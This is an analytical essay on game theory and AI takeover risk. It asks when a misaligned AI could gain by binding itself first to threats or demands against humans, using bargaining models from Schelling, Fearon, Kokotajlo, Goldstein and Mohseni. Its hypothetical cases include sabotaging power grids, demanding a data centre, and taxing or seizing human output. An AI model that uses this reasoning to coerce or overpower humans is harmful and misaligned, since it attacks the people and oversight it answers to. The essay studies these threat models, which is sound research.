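# When an AI's first-mover commitment against humans would matter: the role of relative power

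## What a first-mover commitment is and why relative power matters

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In game theory, a commitment is an action that removes or penalises some of a player's own later options, so that the player will do what it said. An army that burns the bridge behind it has committed itself to fight. A first-mover commitment is one that the other side learns of before it has committed itself. The other side must then find its best reply to a fixed position, which is often to give way.

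Whether an AI could gain much by such a move against humans seems to depend on how strong each side is. One claim is that an AI overwhelmingly stronger than humans needs no commitment, because it can take what it wants, while a weak AI cannot make a credible one, because nobody believes it would or could carry it out. According to the same claim, an AI between these extremes could make a commitment that is both believable and worth a good deal, and the side that commits first could decide the outcome.

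The question arises only if an AI's goals conflict with those of humans. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI systems as two bargaining parties and treats the AI's alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare, as a number between 0 and 1. At 1 there is no conflict, so there is nothing to gain from a threat. The model applies whatever the inner life of AI systems is like, as long as they act as if they pursued goals and those goals can differ from the ones their developers intended.

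### Chicken, the ultimatum game and the power to bind oneself

The usual illustration of commitment is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell of the table lists the payoff of the driver on the left first, then that of the other driver. The exact figures are arbitrary, as long as each driver prefers winning to a tie, a tie to losing, and losing to a crash.

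| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Driver goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The game has two stable outcomes, in each of which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and the payoffs favour neither outcome. Suppose one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other. The first driver can no longer swerve, so the second swerves, because swerving gives −1 and going straight gives −10.

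The commitment can work even if the other driver is unsure that the wheel is gone. Let q be the credibility of the commitment, the probability that it holds and is believed when it is tested. Here, q is the probability the other driver assigns to the wheel being gone; if it is not gone, the first driver will swerve at the last moment. Going straight is then worth (1 − q) − 10q to the other driver, and swerving is worth −q, so swerving is better when q exceeds one in ten. If the crash were worth −1,000 instead of −10, swerving would be better when q exceeded one in a thousand. A doubtful commitment can therefore be effective if the collision would be bad enough, at least against an opponent who calculates expected payoffs in this way.

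The ultimatum game applies the same logic to dividing a prize. One player proposes a split of 100 dollars. The other can accept it, or refuse, in which case both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money prefers one dollar to none, so the proposer can offer one and keep 99. The proposer has this advantage only because the rules forbid counter-offers. Real bargaining has no such rule, so a party that wants the proposer's position has to create it.

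In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is the limit achieves little, since the seller knows the buyer would go higher. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he has a real reason to refuse. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale, and will take it unless he is too angry to accept. Schelling notes that the seller could look for the third person and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the bet works only to the extent that this person is hard to reach.

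Schelling then imagines a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final. The first such offer wins, so bargaining becomes in effect an ultimatum game in which whoever speaks first is the proposer. If only some people can bind themselves in this way, they have an advantage over everyone else. AI systems might come to have this advantage over humans. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, starts from the possibility that advanced AIs will be able to make credible commitments that humans can't.

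Schelling argues that intelligence, wealth and military force are not always advantages in a negotiation. A man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because the threat is more believable. The lower end of the three-part claim, which concerns weak AIs, is therefore less obvious than it looks. Weakness alone would not prevent an AI from making an effective commitment. The AI would have to lack either a way to bind itself that others can check or the ability to do harm that they would make concessions to avoid.

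### Threats and promises

A commitment is either a threat to harm the other side if it refuses or a promise to benefit or spare it if it agrees.

In Schelling's analysis, a threat is peculiar because the threatener does not want to carry it out, either before or after the event. A union that calls a long strike over a few cents loses by it. Once a threat has failed, carrying it out serves no purpose and still hurts the threatener, so an opponent who understands this will ignore the threat unless something forces the threatener to act. The threatener therefore needs to bind itself in advance. Making the punishment more certain makes it less likely that anyone will have to inflict it.

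A promise is necessary whenever one side must act first and rely on what the other does later. Schelling gives the example of corporations' right to be sued. Nobody would lend to them without it, so the right helps them even though it looks like a burden. Promises can fail even when both sides badly want them. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner, and the prisoner may sincerely want to promise silence in return, but neither can find a way to make that promise binding.

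In practice, a threat requires a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling gives the example of the warning "One more step and I shoot", which can stop someone only if they believe that stopping will prevent the shot. This assurance is easy to give when the aim is to deter the other side from doing something, but much harder when the aim is to make the other side act, for which Schelling coined the word "compellence". A party that gives up a mile under threat wants to know that there will be no demand for a second mile. An AI that demanded control of a data centre and threatened sabotage would have the same difficulty. Humans would have to believe that it would do the damage if they refused, and that if they complied it would not do the damage or return with a larger demand.

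A powerful actor may find promises useful even when it has no use for threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), for example, deals with a United States that has gained a decisive advantage over its rivals through AI. It defines a credible commitment as a pledge that adversaries believe the pledging side will keep, and considers "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the country to trample those rivals, even if it later wanted to.

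### What "relative power" consists of

In a conflict between an AI and humans, "stronger" and "weaker" can refer to three separate things. The first is p, the probability that the AI wins if bargaining ends in open conflict. The second is each side's ability to hurt the other, measured by the costs of conflict, c_A for the AI and c_H for humans, as fractions of everything at stake. The third is each side's ability to do without the other.

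Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same 1966 book, is about the difference between winning and hurting. Two armies cannot both overpower each other, but two sides can both inflict terrible pain, and one side's suffering does not relieve the other's. In the 1940s the Jews in Palestine could not expel the British, but through terrorism they could cause enough fear and frustration to influence British decisions. When Schelling wrote, nobody believed that the Soviet Union could take Hawaii, but nobody doubted that it could kill people and destroy buildings there.

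Schelling also anticipates the upper end of the claim when he writes that "with enough military force a country may not need to bargain". But he adds that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. A policeman can knock a man unconscious, but to walk him to jail he needs the man to use his own legs, so he applies a painful hold that eases as long as the man cooperates. Similarly, a party that is likely to win may not get what it wants afterwards if it still needs something from the loser.

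Mohseni's model represents the AI's independence from humans with a parameter θ, the fraction of the AI's productivity that remains when humans no longer receive the share of resources that sustains their labour, institutions and infrastructure. At θ = 0 the AI depends on humans completely, and at θ = 1 not at all. A second parameter, γ, measures the loss that humans can impose on the AI, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all resources at full productivity. Mohseni distinguishes both from bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience, speed of action and commitment itself. When an AI is fully independent of humans and cares nothing for them, only the loss they can impose gives it a reason to bargain. A bargain can then be better for the AI than conflict and leave humans better off than they were before AI only if γ exceeds the share of resources that humans need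 to be as well off as they were.

An AI can be strong in one component of relative power and weak in another. Imagine an AI that has worked its way into the control systems of several electricity grids. It would almost certainly lose an open conflict, because humans could find and shut down the data centres it runs on, but it could cause weeks of blackouts first. It also depends on humans to make its chips and maintain the power stations. Its threat would be serious even though it has little chance of winning. Now imagine another AI that would almost certainly win a war, but whose chips come from factories that only people can run. Victory could ruin it, so it has every reason to bargain and might have a use for a commitment despite its superior force.

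The balance of power therefore can't be measured on a single scale with one middle range. Commitments would be superfluous for an AI only if it were ahead in all three respects: sure to win, hard to hurt and in need of nothing that humans supply.

### Commitment races, and who counts as first

If the first commitment wins, both sides have a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worked out what this could mean for AI. The argument concerns consequentialists in a narrow sense, meaning agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. They ignore history, so it makes no difference to them whether their options result from somebody's earlier malice.

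Kokotajlo calls consequentialists bullies and cowards. Both descriptions follow from judging actions only by their expected consequences. A consequentialist will threaten whenever it expects the victim to yield without retaliating, because it has no other reason to hold back. When it faces a credible threat, it compares the future consequences of yielding and refusing, and yields if that is better. It ignores the fact that the other side created the dilemma on purpose, because that is in the past. Reputation normally discourages yielding. A child who hands over lunch money once can expect to hand it over again, and so has a reason to refuse. When the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little, that reason is too weak to stop a consequentialist from yielding.

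When two such agents interact, each knows that the other will adapt to any commitment it learns of in time. Each therefore wants to commit first, even if that means thinking less. This situation is called a commitment race. Both would do better if both took longer to study the situation and each other, but an agent that keeps studying risks having to adapt to a commitment the other has already made.

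Whether a commitment comes first depends on when the other side learns of it. In Kokotajlo's account, the agents learn about each other at different times, and each gives way to the commitments it has learned of so far. A commitment made years ago in secret therefore puts no pressure on anyone. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but the machine deters nobody because the Soviets plan to announce it a few days later. Schelling had made the same point with letters. Suppose that an offer becomes binding when the sender signs it, but the other side learns of it only on delivery. If two letters cross in the post, both parties can be bound to incompatible positions, and there is no sale. A party that cannot receive mail may even have the advantage, provided that the other side knows this, because it cannot be deterred from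 signing by any message.

In the worst case Kokotajlo imagines, two AIs separately resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give. These solutions are two different mathematical rules for a reasonable division. Years later the AIs meet, discover the difference and are locked into all-out war.

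Kokotajlo expects more trouble of this sort from advanced AI than from people, for several reasons. An AI could take on a devastating commitment by changing its code, whereas people can rarely summon lifelong resolve at will. A friend of Kokotajlo's, for example, used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but the threat was harmless because she had no way to commit herself to it. An AI could also make its commitments credible more easily, and some AIs would be harder to retaliate against. These are conjectures. Kokotajlo describes the post's claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and later writers have disputed how hard the problem is. The larger gap for the question of AI and humans is that Kokotajlo hardly discusses relative power, except in the remark about retaliation.

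### Goldstein's "middle" of AI capability

The published work closest to the idea of a middle range is Goldstein's (2025) *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the bargaining model of war to a conflict between humans and AI. In that model, war is a lottery that destroys some of what the sides are fighting over. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of the disputed resources, a side with a 50 per cent chance of winning can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent of the original total. Because of this destruction, there is normally a bargaining range, a set of divisions that both sides prefer to war, and the puzzle is why they would ever fail to agree on one.

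Goldstein confines the analysis to AI systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically and possess roughly human-level power. The power condition leaves what he calls a wide "middle" of the range of AI capabilities, where systems could carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or chemical and biological terrorism. He excludes much weaker systems because they would pose little risk, even if their goals conflicted with ours. He also excludes dramatically stronger ones because strategic models don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. As the disparity in power becomes extreme, the stronger side loses less and less from conflict. Peter Salib and Goldstein, in a work on legal rights for AI that Mohseni quotes, similarly set aside the most capable AIs as systems that may "simply not need anything from humans".

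This is a restriction on a model of war. Goldstein does not offer a theory of commitment, and his reasons support the three-part claim unevenly. They fit well at the upper end, since a side that can fight while losing almost nothing has little need to commit itself in advance. At the lower end, he is concerned with how much harm a weak system could do, but the claim is about whether anyone would believe such a system. The "commitment problems" he discusses also differ from first-mover commitments. They arise when an AI that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain later, whereas a first-mover commitment typically relies on a threat. When he turns to shifts of power, he equates power with the chance of victory. By that measure the AI in the electricity grids would count as weak, although humans would have good reason to take its threat seriously.

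## What a binding demand is worth at each balance of power

A binding demand can win only what the other side would rather give up than fight over. The bargaining model of war that Goldstein applies to AI can be used to calculate that amount. The model comes from political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon wrote about states, but the algebra is the same for an AI and humans.

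### The bargaining range

Let everything at stake be worth 1, and let x be the AI's share, so that humans keep 1 − x. If the two sides fight, the winner takes everything, but whoever wins, the AI loses c_A and humans lose c_H from the fighting. The AI wins with probability p, so it expects p − c_A from a conflict, and humans expect 1 − p − c_H. These are the disagreement payoffs, what each side expects if they reach no agreement.

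The AI prefers a share x to conflict when x > p − c_A. Humans prefer the same deal to conflict when 1 − x > 1 − p − c_H, that is, when x < p + c_H. The bargaining range therefore runs from p − c_A to p + c_H, and its width is c_A + c_H. The AI's share must be between 0 and 1, so the range is cut off at those limits if the formulas go past them.

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. They can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

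The model measures costs relative to what is at stake, so the same damage counts for more when less is at stake. Suppose a conflict would do humans damage worth 5 per cent of everything they and the AI could ever fight over, but the AI demands something worth only 1 per cent. If fighting over that demand would do the same damage, c_H is 5 rather than 0.05, and humans would rather hand over everything the AI demands than fight. A small enough demand can succeed completely at almost any balance of power, provided humans believe it and don't expect another one to follow.

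In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fraction d of the stakes, so the AI's disagreement payoff is p(1 − d) and the humans' is (1 − p)(1 − d). Humans would concede at most everything except their own disagreement payoff, or 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Goldstein's text mistakenly gives (1 − p)(1 − d) as the upper limit. In his example, with even chances and 20 per cent destroyed, that would make the range 0.4 to 0.4 instead of the correct 0.4 to 0.6. For any p, the correct range has width d.

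The range can disappear if one of Fearon's assumptions fails. One is that both sides recognise a single true chance of victory. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and humans put it at 0.4, with costs of 0.2 on each side. The AI will not take less than 0.6 and humans will not give more than 0.6, so the range shrinks to a single point. In general, no range remains if the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than c_A + c_H. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war of this kind.

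Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling with the stakes. He thinks this is plausible for heads of state, with Hitler as a possible exception. It is less obvious for an AI, which might place little value on getting anything less than nearly everything. Suppose an AI values a share x of the stakes at x⁴, has an even chance of winning everything, and loses 0.2 by fighting whether or not it wins. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to it. If humans would concede at most a 0.7 share, which the AI values at only 0.24, it fights.

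Finally, the stakes have to be divisible. Fearon thinks they nearly always are in principle, because the sides can compensate each other or draw lots, as Mafia dons have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when they are not. The hard cases for AI are its freedom to improve itself and humans' ability to switch it off. Goldstein points out that any compromise on these would change the balance of power.

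### Which end of the range

The model so far does not determine where in the range the two sides will settle. Schelling had noticed that at least one side would have been willing to retreat from any given point inside such a range, and that the other side knows this. Economists usually resolve the question with models in which the parties either take turns making offers or build reputations. Dutta (2023) presents Schelling's struggle to commit as a third approach.

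Commitment determines which point in the range the two sides reach. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, one state changes the status quo, for example by seizing territory, and the other must either accept the change or go to war to reverse it. The first state does best by taking as much as the other will accept without fighting. An AI that bound itself first would therefore get p + c_H, and if humans bound themselves first, the AI would get p − c_A. (At the exact limit the other side is indifferent between accepting and fighting, so in practice the first mover has to leave it slightly more.) The difference between the two outcomes is c_A + c_H, the full width of the range.

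Each side's reward for going first thus comes from the damage a conflict would do to the other. A change in the AI's chance of winning moves the whole range up or down without changing its width, except where the range is cut off at 0 or 1.

### Three illustrative cases

To estimate what commitment is worth to the AI, we have to assume what would happen without it. A natural assumption is that the AI and humans would split the range evenly, which puts the AI at the midpoint. A successful first commitment moves the AI to the top of the range, so it gains half the range's width.

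The table shows what a binding demand is worth for three hypothetical AIs. The middle case is Fearon's $100 example, expressed in fractions. The credibility values are also assumptions. The weak AI's is low because humans would doubt that it could or would carry out its threat, and the dominant AI's is 1. The dominant AI's costs are small on the assumption that it could overcome resistance quickly.

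| | Weak AI | Middle case | Dominant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (p) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Cost of conflict to the AI (c_A) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Cost of conflict to humans (c_H) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Bargaining range | 0 to 0.07 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.97 to 1 |
| AI's share without commitment | 0.035 | 0.5 | 0.985 |
| AI's share after a successful commitment | 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Gain | 0.035 | 0.2 | 0.015 |
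| Assumed credibility (q) | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Gain multiplied by q | about 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.015 |

On these figures, commitment is worth about nine times as much to the AI in the middle case as to the dominant AI, and 80 times as much as to the weak one. As the three-part claim predicts, its value is highest in the middle case.

Multiplying by q assumes that a disbelieved commitment does the AI no harm, because humans ignore it and the two sides still divide the range evenly. This assumption favors the AI. If the AI has really bound itself and humans wrongly think it is bluffing, there will be a conflict, and the AI will drop to the bottom of the range. If every disbelieved commitment ended in conflict, the expected change in the AI's share would be half the width of the range multiplied by 2q − 1, which is negative whenever q is below one half. The AI in the middle case would gain 0.08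 instead of 0.14. The weak AI would lose about 0.03 of its 0.035, so it would do better not to commit.

The value of committing also depends on the assumption that the range would otherwise be divided evenly. An AI that could get nine tenths of the range by ordinary bargaining, perhaps because it can wait longer, would gain only the last tenth by committing, which is 0.04 in the middle case. If an AI instead expects humans to commit first unless it does, it stands to gain the whole range, or 0.4.

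### Why the hump is not a theorem

Most of the hump comes from differences in the three AIs' costs and credibility rather than in their chance of winning. If conflict cost each side 0.2 in all three cases, a successful commitment would be worth 0.11 to the weak AI, 0.2 to the middle one and 0.11 to the dominant one. The remaining hump is shallow and exists only because the range cannot extend below 0 or above 1. Goldstein's version of the model has no hump before credibility is taken into account. In that version, if war would destroy 40 per cent of the stakes, the range is 0.4 wide at every balance of power, and commitment is always worth 0.2. The likely winner bears most of the loss, since most of what the war destroys would have been its own.

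An AI that is sure to win a war can get between 1 − c_A and 1, so a successful first commitment is worth half of c_A to it. An AI that is sure to lose can get between 0 and c_H, so one is worth half of c_H to it. In both cases, the value of commitment depends on how much a war would cost the side that is sure to win.

An AI that is certain to win a war has little use for commitment only if it can also win without much destruction. Suppose the war would destroy 30 per cent of everything. The AI might need the factories and power stations where the fighting would take place, or the people who run them. Its share under an agreement could then range from 0.7 to 1. An even division of that range gives it 0.85, and a fully credible commitment adds 0.15. This is slightly more than the 0.14 of the middle case, so the right-hand side of the hump disappears. The AI would also need to bind itself to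 be sure of full credibility. Fighting would leave it with 0.7, less than the 0.85 it could have had by agreement, so humans would have reason to doubt that it would fight for more.

The left-hand side of the hump is no more secure. If the weak AI from the table could do enormous damage, so that c_H was 0.5 instead of 0.05, it would still have only a 2 per cent chance of winning, but its range would go from 0 to 0.52. An even division would give it 0.26, and a believed commitment would bring it another 0.26, more than the 0.2 in the middle case. At a credibility (q) of 0.05, the expected gain is only 0.013, but it would match the middle case if q rose to about 0.54. A harm of this size would be a catastrophe, something like a very severe engineered pandemic, and few weak systems could cause one. For those that could, only low credibility keeps the value of commitment down in the model.

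### When the AI does not know what humans would concede

All these cases assume that the first mover knows exactly how far it can push the other side. Schelling warned that a party can bind itself to demanding more than the other can concede, which leads to stalemate or breakdown. Fearon shows that when both sides agree on p but the first mover doesn't know the other's costs, a larger demand gains more if the other side accepts it but is also more likely to start a war.

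The effect can be large. In the middle case, suppose the AI knows only that c_H lies somewhere between 0 and 0.4, with every value equally likely, so that the average is still 0.2. Humans will resist a demand of 0.5 + t if c_H is less than t, which has a probability of t/0.4. If they resist, the AI gets its conflict payoff of 0.3. Its expected payoff is therefore

(1 − t/0.4) × (0.5 + t) + (t/0.4) × 0.3

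which is highest at t = 0.1. The AI demands 0.6, there is a war one time in four, and the AI can expect 0.525. Its gain over an even division has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.025, even though it has committed itself perfectly. If it knew that c_H lay between 0.15 and 0.25, it would do best to demand 0.65. Humans would always accept that, and the AI would keep a gain of 0.15. Good information about humans is thus worth nearly as much to the AI as the ability to bind itself.

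An AI with lower war costs would take bigger risks. With c_A at 0.01 and c_H again anywhere between 0 and 0.4, the best demand is about 0.695, and the chance of war is almost one half. Fearon proves more generally that when the first mover's war costs are small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

Humans could not remove this risk by telling the AI what they would fight over. However much a war would actually harm them, they would want to make the announcement that led to the smallest demand, so the AI would learn nothing from it. Fearon shows that, as long as the first mover doesn't choose between demands at random, statements that don't directly affect either side's payoffs change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

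### Leaders and followers in other games

The take-it-or-leave-it demand is an example of a Stackelberg game, in which one player, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, chooses the best reply. Some results about these games apply far beyond bargaining.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to illustrate the advantage of leading. The leader chooses a row and the follower a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

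| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play Up, which gives it 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 2. Just announcing Down would not be enough, because if the follower played Right, the leader would want to switch to Up and get 3. The follower would expect the switch and play Left.

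The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, which picks actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the leader commits to playing Down 51 per cent of the time and Up 49 per cent. Right is then worth 0.51 to the follower and Left 0.49, so the follower plays Right, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probabilities approach one half, this payoff approaches 2.5. The follower must know the probabilities but must not see the result of the draw before replying. Security agencies use this principle. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, cites Los Angeles International Airport, which has used such methods to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols since 2007.

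Letchford defines the value of commitment as the leader's payoff with commitment divided by the payoff without it. In Conitzer's game, this ratio is 2 for a commitment to a single action and 2.5 for a commitment to a mixed strategy. The ratio has no general upper limit, even in games with two players and two actions each. In a family of games that Letchford constructs, commitment can raise the leader's payoff from 0.01 to 0.99, or from even closer to 0 to even closer to 1. But when players choose routes through a network and the delay on each link is proportional to the number of players using it, commitment can divide the leader's delay by at most the number of players.

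This ratio ranks the three AIs in the earlier table differently. A successful commitment doubles the weak AI's share, multiplies the share in the middle case by 1.4 and raises the dominant AI's share by only 1.5 per cent. The weak AI ranks first because it starts with almost nothing. The absolute gain is the better measure of how much humans could lose.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proved that in a two-player game where the leader may use mixed strategies, the leader does at least as well as in the equilibria of the same game with simultaneous moves. Conitzer explains that this is plausible because the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in the simultaneous game. The follower's old strategy is still a best reply to it, so the leader loses nothing, at least if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

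The guarantee fails with three or more players, as von Stengel and Zamir (2004) had already found in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. This limits how far the theorem applies to AI, since "humans" are many governments, companies and individuals, and there may be several AIs with different goals. If an AI made a commitment against one government, others could respond in ways that left it worse off than if it had made no commitment.

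Committing to a single action can hurt a player even in a two-player game. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a player who commits to Rock and tells the opponent lets the opponent win by playing Paper. A player who commits to choosing each of the three with equal probability neither gains nor loses by it. The same is true of committing to the best mixed strategy in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. According to John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most a player can guarantee by moving first with a mixed strategy equals what that player can get by moving second against the opponent's best mixed strategy, so neither player has a reason to race to commit first.

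Dividing a fixed total between an AI and humans is not a zero-sum game if conflict would destroy something they could have shared. The first mover's advantage comes from the threat of that destruction. If both c_A and c_H fell to zero, the bargaining range would shrink to the single point p, and the AI would get the same share whoever committed first.

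## Why an overwhelmingly stronger AI gains little by binding itself

Once an AI is practically certain to win a conflict, the value of a commitment to it depends only on how much it would lose by fighting. It would lose data centres and power stations to damage, and use up resources in winning. It would also lose whatever humans supplied before the conflict, such as labour, chips and repairs. A stronger AI may win faster and lose less in the fighting. If machines also take over the work that people did for it, the AI loses almost nothing in a conflict. An agreement is valuable only because it avoids these losses, so the AI would then gain almost nothing by committing itself.

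An overwhelmingly stronger AI would also not need to bind itself to make its threats credible. Unlike the threatener in Schelling's analysis, an AI that loses nothing by fighting would not be reluctant to carry out its threats, and humans would know this.

Even an AI that was certain to defeat humans would have something to gain from a commitment if it could win only through a very destructive war, or if it still needed people to make its chips.

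### How much an uncaring AI would leave to humans

Mohseni combines these losses in one condition, using the AI's independence, θ, and the damage humans can do to it, γ. The model has one unit of resources to divide between humans and an AI. Mohseni assumes that if bargaining fails, the AI always takes all the resources, but works at the reduced productivity θ and loses a further fraction γ. Only the size of these losses varies.

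Let κ be the AI's capability, its output per unit of resources at full productivity, and let h be the share that an agreement leaves to humans. If the agreement keeps the AI fully productive, an AI that cares nothing for humans gets κ(1 − h) from it and κ(θ − γ) without it. It therefore prefers the agreement when

h < 1 − θ + γ.

The right-hand side is all the leverage humans have. The term 1 − θ is the AI's dependence on them, and γ is the cost they can impose. Now let x_h be the share humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. An uncaring AI will leave them more than that only if

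x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The share x_h can be well below 1 because AI makes resources in human hands more productive. In Mohseni's main example, productivity has tripled, so humans need a third of the resources to live as well as they once did with all of them.

The table applies the model to four levels of independence. It uses Mohseni's example, in which humans would lose half their pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed, and sets γ to zero. Humans then accept any share above about 0.13.

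| Independence (θ) | Most the AI would leave to humans | Least humans would accept | Width of the bargaining range | Could humans be as well off as before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.13 | None | No |

A commitment can only change the outcome within the bargaining range, so an AI gains less from one as it becomes more independent. In the bottom row, the AI would rather take everything than leave humans the smallest share they would accept. Commitment looks most valuable for the most dependent AI in these figures, but only because the model assumes that AI is certain to win. Whether humans would believe its threats is a separate question.

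Horses are a precedent for what can happen as θ rises. Mohseni points out that most horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

### Bargaining power matters before dominance

Leverage makes a good agreement possible for humans, but they may not get it. In Mohseni's model, the outcome also depends on bargaining power, which includes commitment. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans end up with the larger of what they would have after a breakdown and what it takes to keep them working. In the example above, that is half their pre-AI welfare, even if the AI depends on them completely.

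Mohseni also follows a hypothetical AI whose capability grows a thousandfold while its independence (θ) and bargaining power also grow. Humans fall below their pre-AI welfare 27 per cent of the way along this path, when θ is only about a third. At 63 per cent, θ passes two thirds, beyond which no bargain could keep an uncaring AI from leaving humans worse off. Mohseni chose the path for illustration, and other assumptions would give other figures. But it shows how an AI that still needs people could use its bargaining power to leave them worse off than before it existed.

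A commitment that gains a dominant AI little could still be a disaster for humans. In the earlier comparison of three AIs, a commitment raised the dominant AI's share from 0.985 to 1, which took away everything humans had left. If AI had made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, humans could have lived better on that last 1.5 per cent than they did before AI. A dominant AI would have little reason to make such a commitment, but it would have no reason to refrain if binding itself had no downside.

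### Why capability alone does not settle the matter

The AI compares its gain from an agreement with its gain from taking everything. Its capability, κ, multiplies both gains, so it cancels out. An AI that becomes a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much either way, so if nothing else changes, it has the same reason to bargain as before.

In practice, γ and θ would probably both change as an AI became more capable. γ is the fraction of the AI's potential output that humans can destroy, so a fixed amount of damage yields a smaller γ as that output grows. If humans can destroy 10 units of output, γ is 0.1 for an AI that could produce 100 units and 0.001 for one that could produce 10,000. The AI's independence, θ, would rise if AI could do all the work people do and robots could build and maintain the supply chain for computing. Mohseni assumes that θ will rise with capability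 but does not derive this, and allows that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. Anyone who wants to know how close an AI is to having no use for bargaining should therefore measure what it still needs from humans as well as how capable it is.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) exclude the most powerful AIs from *AI Rights for Human Safety*, their proposal to give AI systems legal rights, for essentially the same reason. They define high-power systems as those that could reliably overpower humanity. Such a system might need nothing from humans and run no risk in attacking them (θ = 1 and γ = 0 in Mohseni's notation). It could then simply take whatever it would gain from a right to make contracts with people.

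But Salib and Goldstein doubt that every superintelligent AI would belong in this category, because of comparative advantage. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. An AI that could design spacecraft gives up valuable design work whenever it mines its own metal, so it may do better to let humans mine.

Mohseni answers that comparative advantage shows only that θ is below 1. Humans' contribution must also be worth more than the share they need. If people add 2 per cent to an AI's output but need 10 per cent of the resources to live as they did before AI, an AI that doesn't care about them has no reason to provide that much. Even a large human contribution may earn little if several groups can supply it, because they will undercut each other until the supplier gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The AI can drive down what it gives in return without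 committing itself to anything.

### A dominant AI that still wants what humans make

An AI could overpower humans and still depend on what they produce. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers a superintelligent AI that no government can punish and no human can escape, but which needs zinc from humans to make paperclips. In each period it can buy the zinc, seize all of it, or take part of it as a tax. Buying is never the best choice, because taxing costs less. Seizing everything brings in the most at first, but people who lose everything have little reason to go on producing.

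Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything in the first period, s what it can seize in each later period, and T what it gets from taxing in each period. Let δ be its discount factor, the present value of one unit received a period later. Taxing is at least as good as seizing when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI taxes when δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient enough to do this, because it has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. The reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that an autocrat with a monopoly on theft has an "encompassing interest" in the prosperity of their victims.

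This would protect humans from total plunder, but it might not protect them from much else. Thompson acknowledges that the same logic applies to slavery, where the AI would be a rational slave-owner that feeds and educates its workers because they then produce more. In Mohseni's example, keeping humans productive takes 5 per cent of the resources, far less than the third they need to live as well as they did before AI.

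The AI doesn't need to commit itself to moderate taxes, because it is patient enough to tax moderately anyway. But it might still gain from a commitment. Rulers have sometimes limited their own power so that their subjects would invest more, and Thompson suggests that an AI could adopt a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share for the same reason. If people who trusted the cap produced enough to raise the AI's take from 40 to 45, the promise would be worth 5 to it in every period. Humans might gain too, because they would keep more of what they made. The promise's value would come from human work, so the AI's military superiority wouldn't reduce it.

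In another version of the model, the AI has only one chance to take anything from humans. Humans gain here by moving first. They produce just enough for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing, and a sufficiently patient AI then pays in advance for the zinc it wants.

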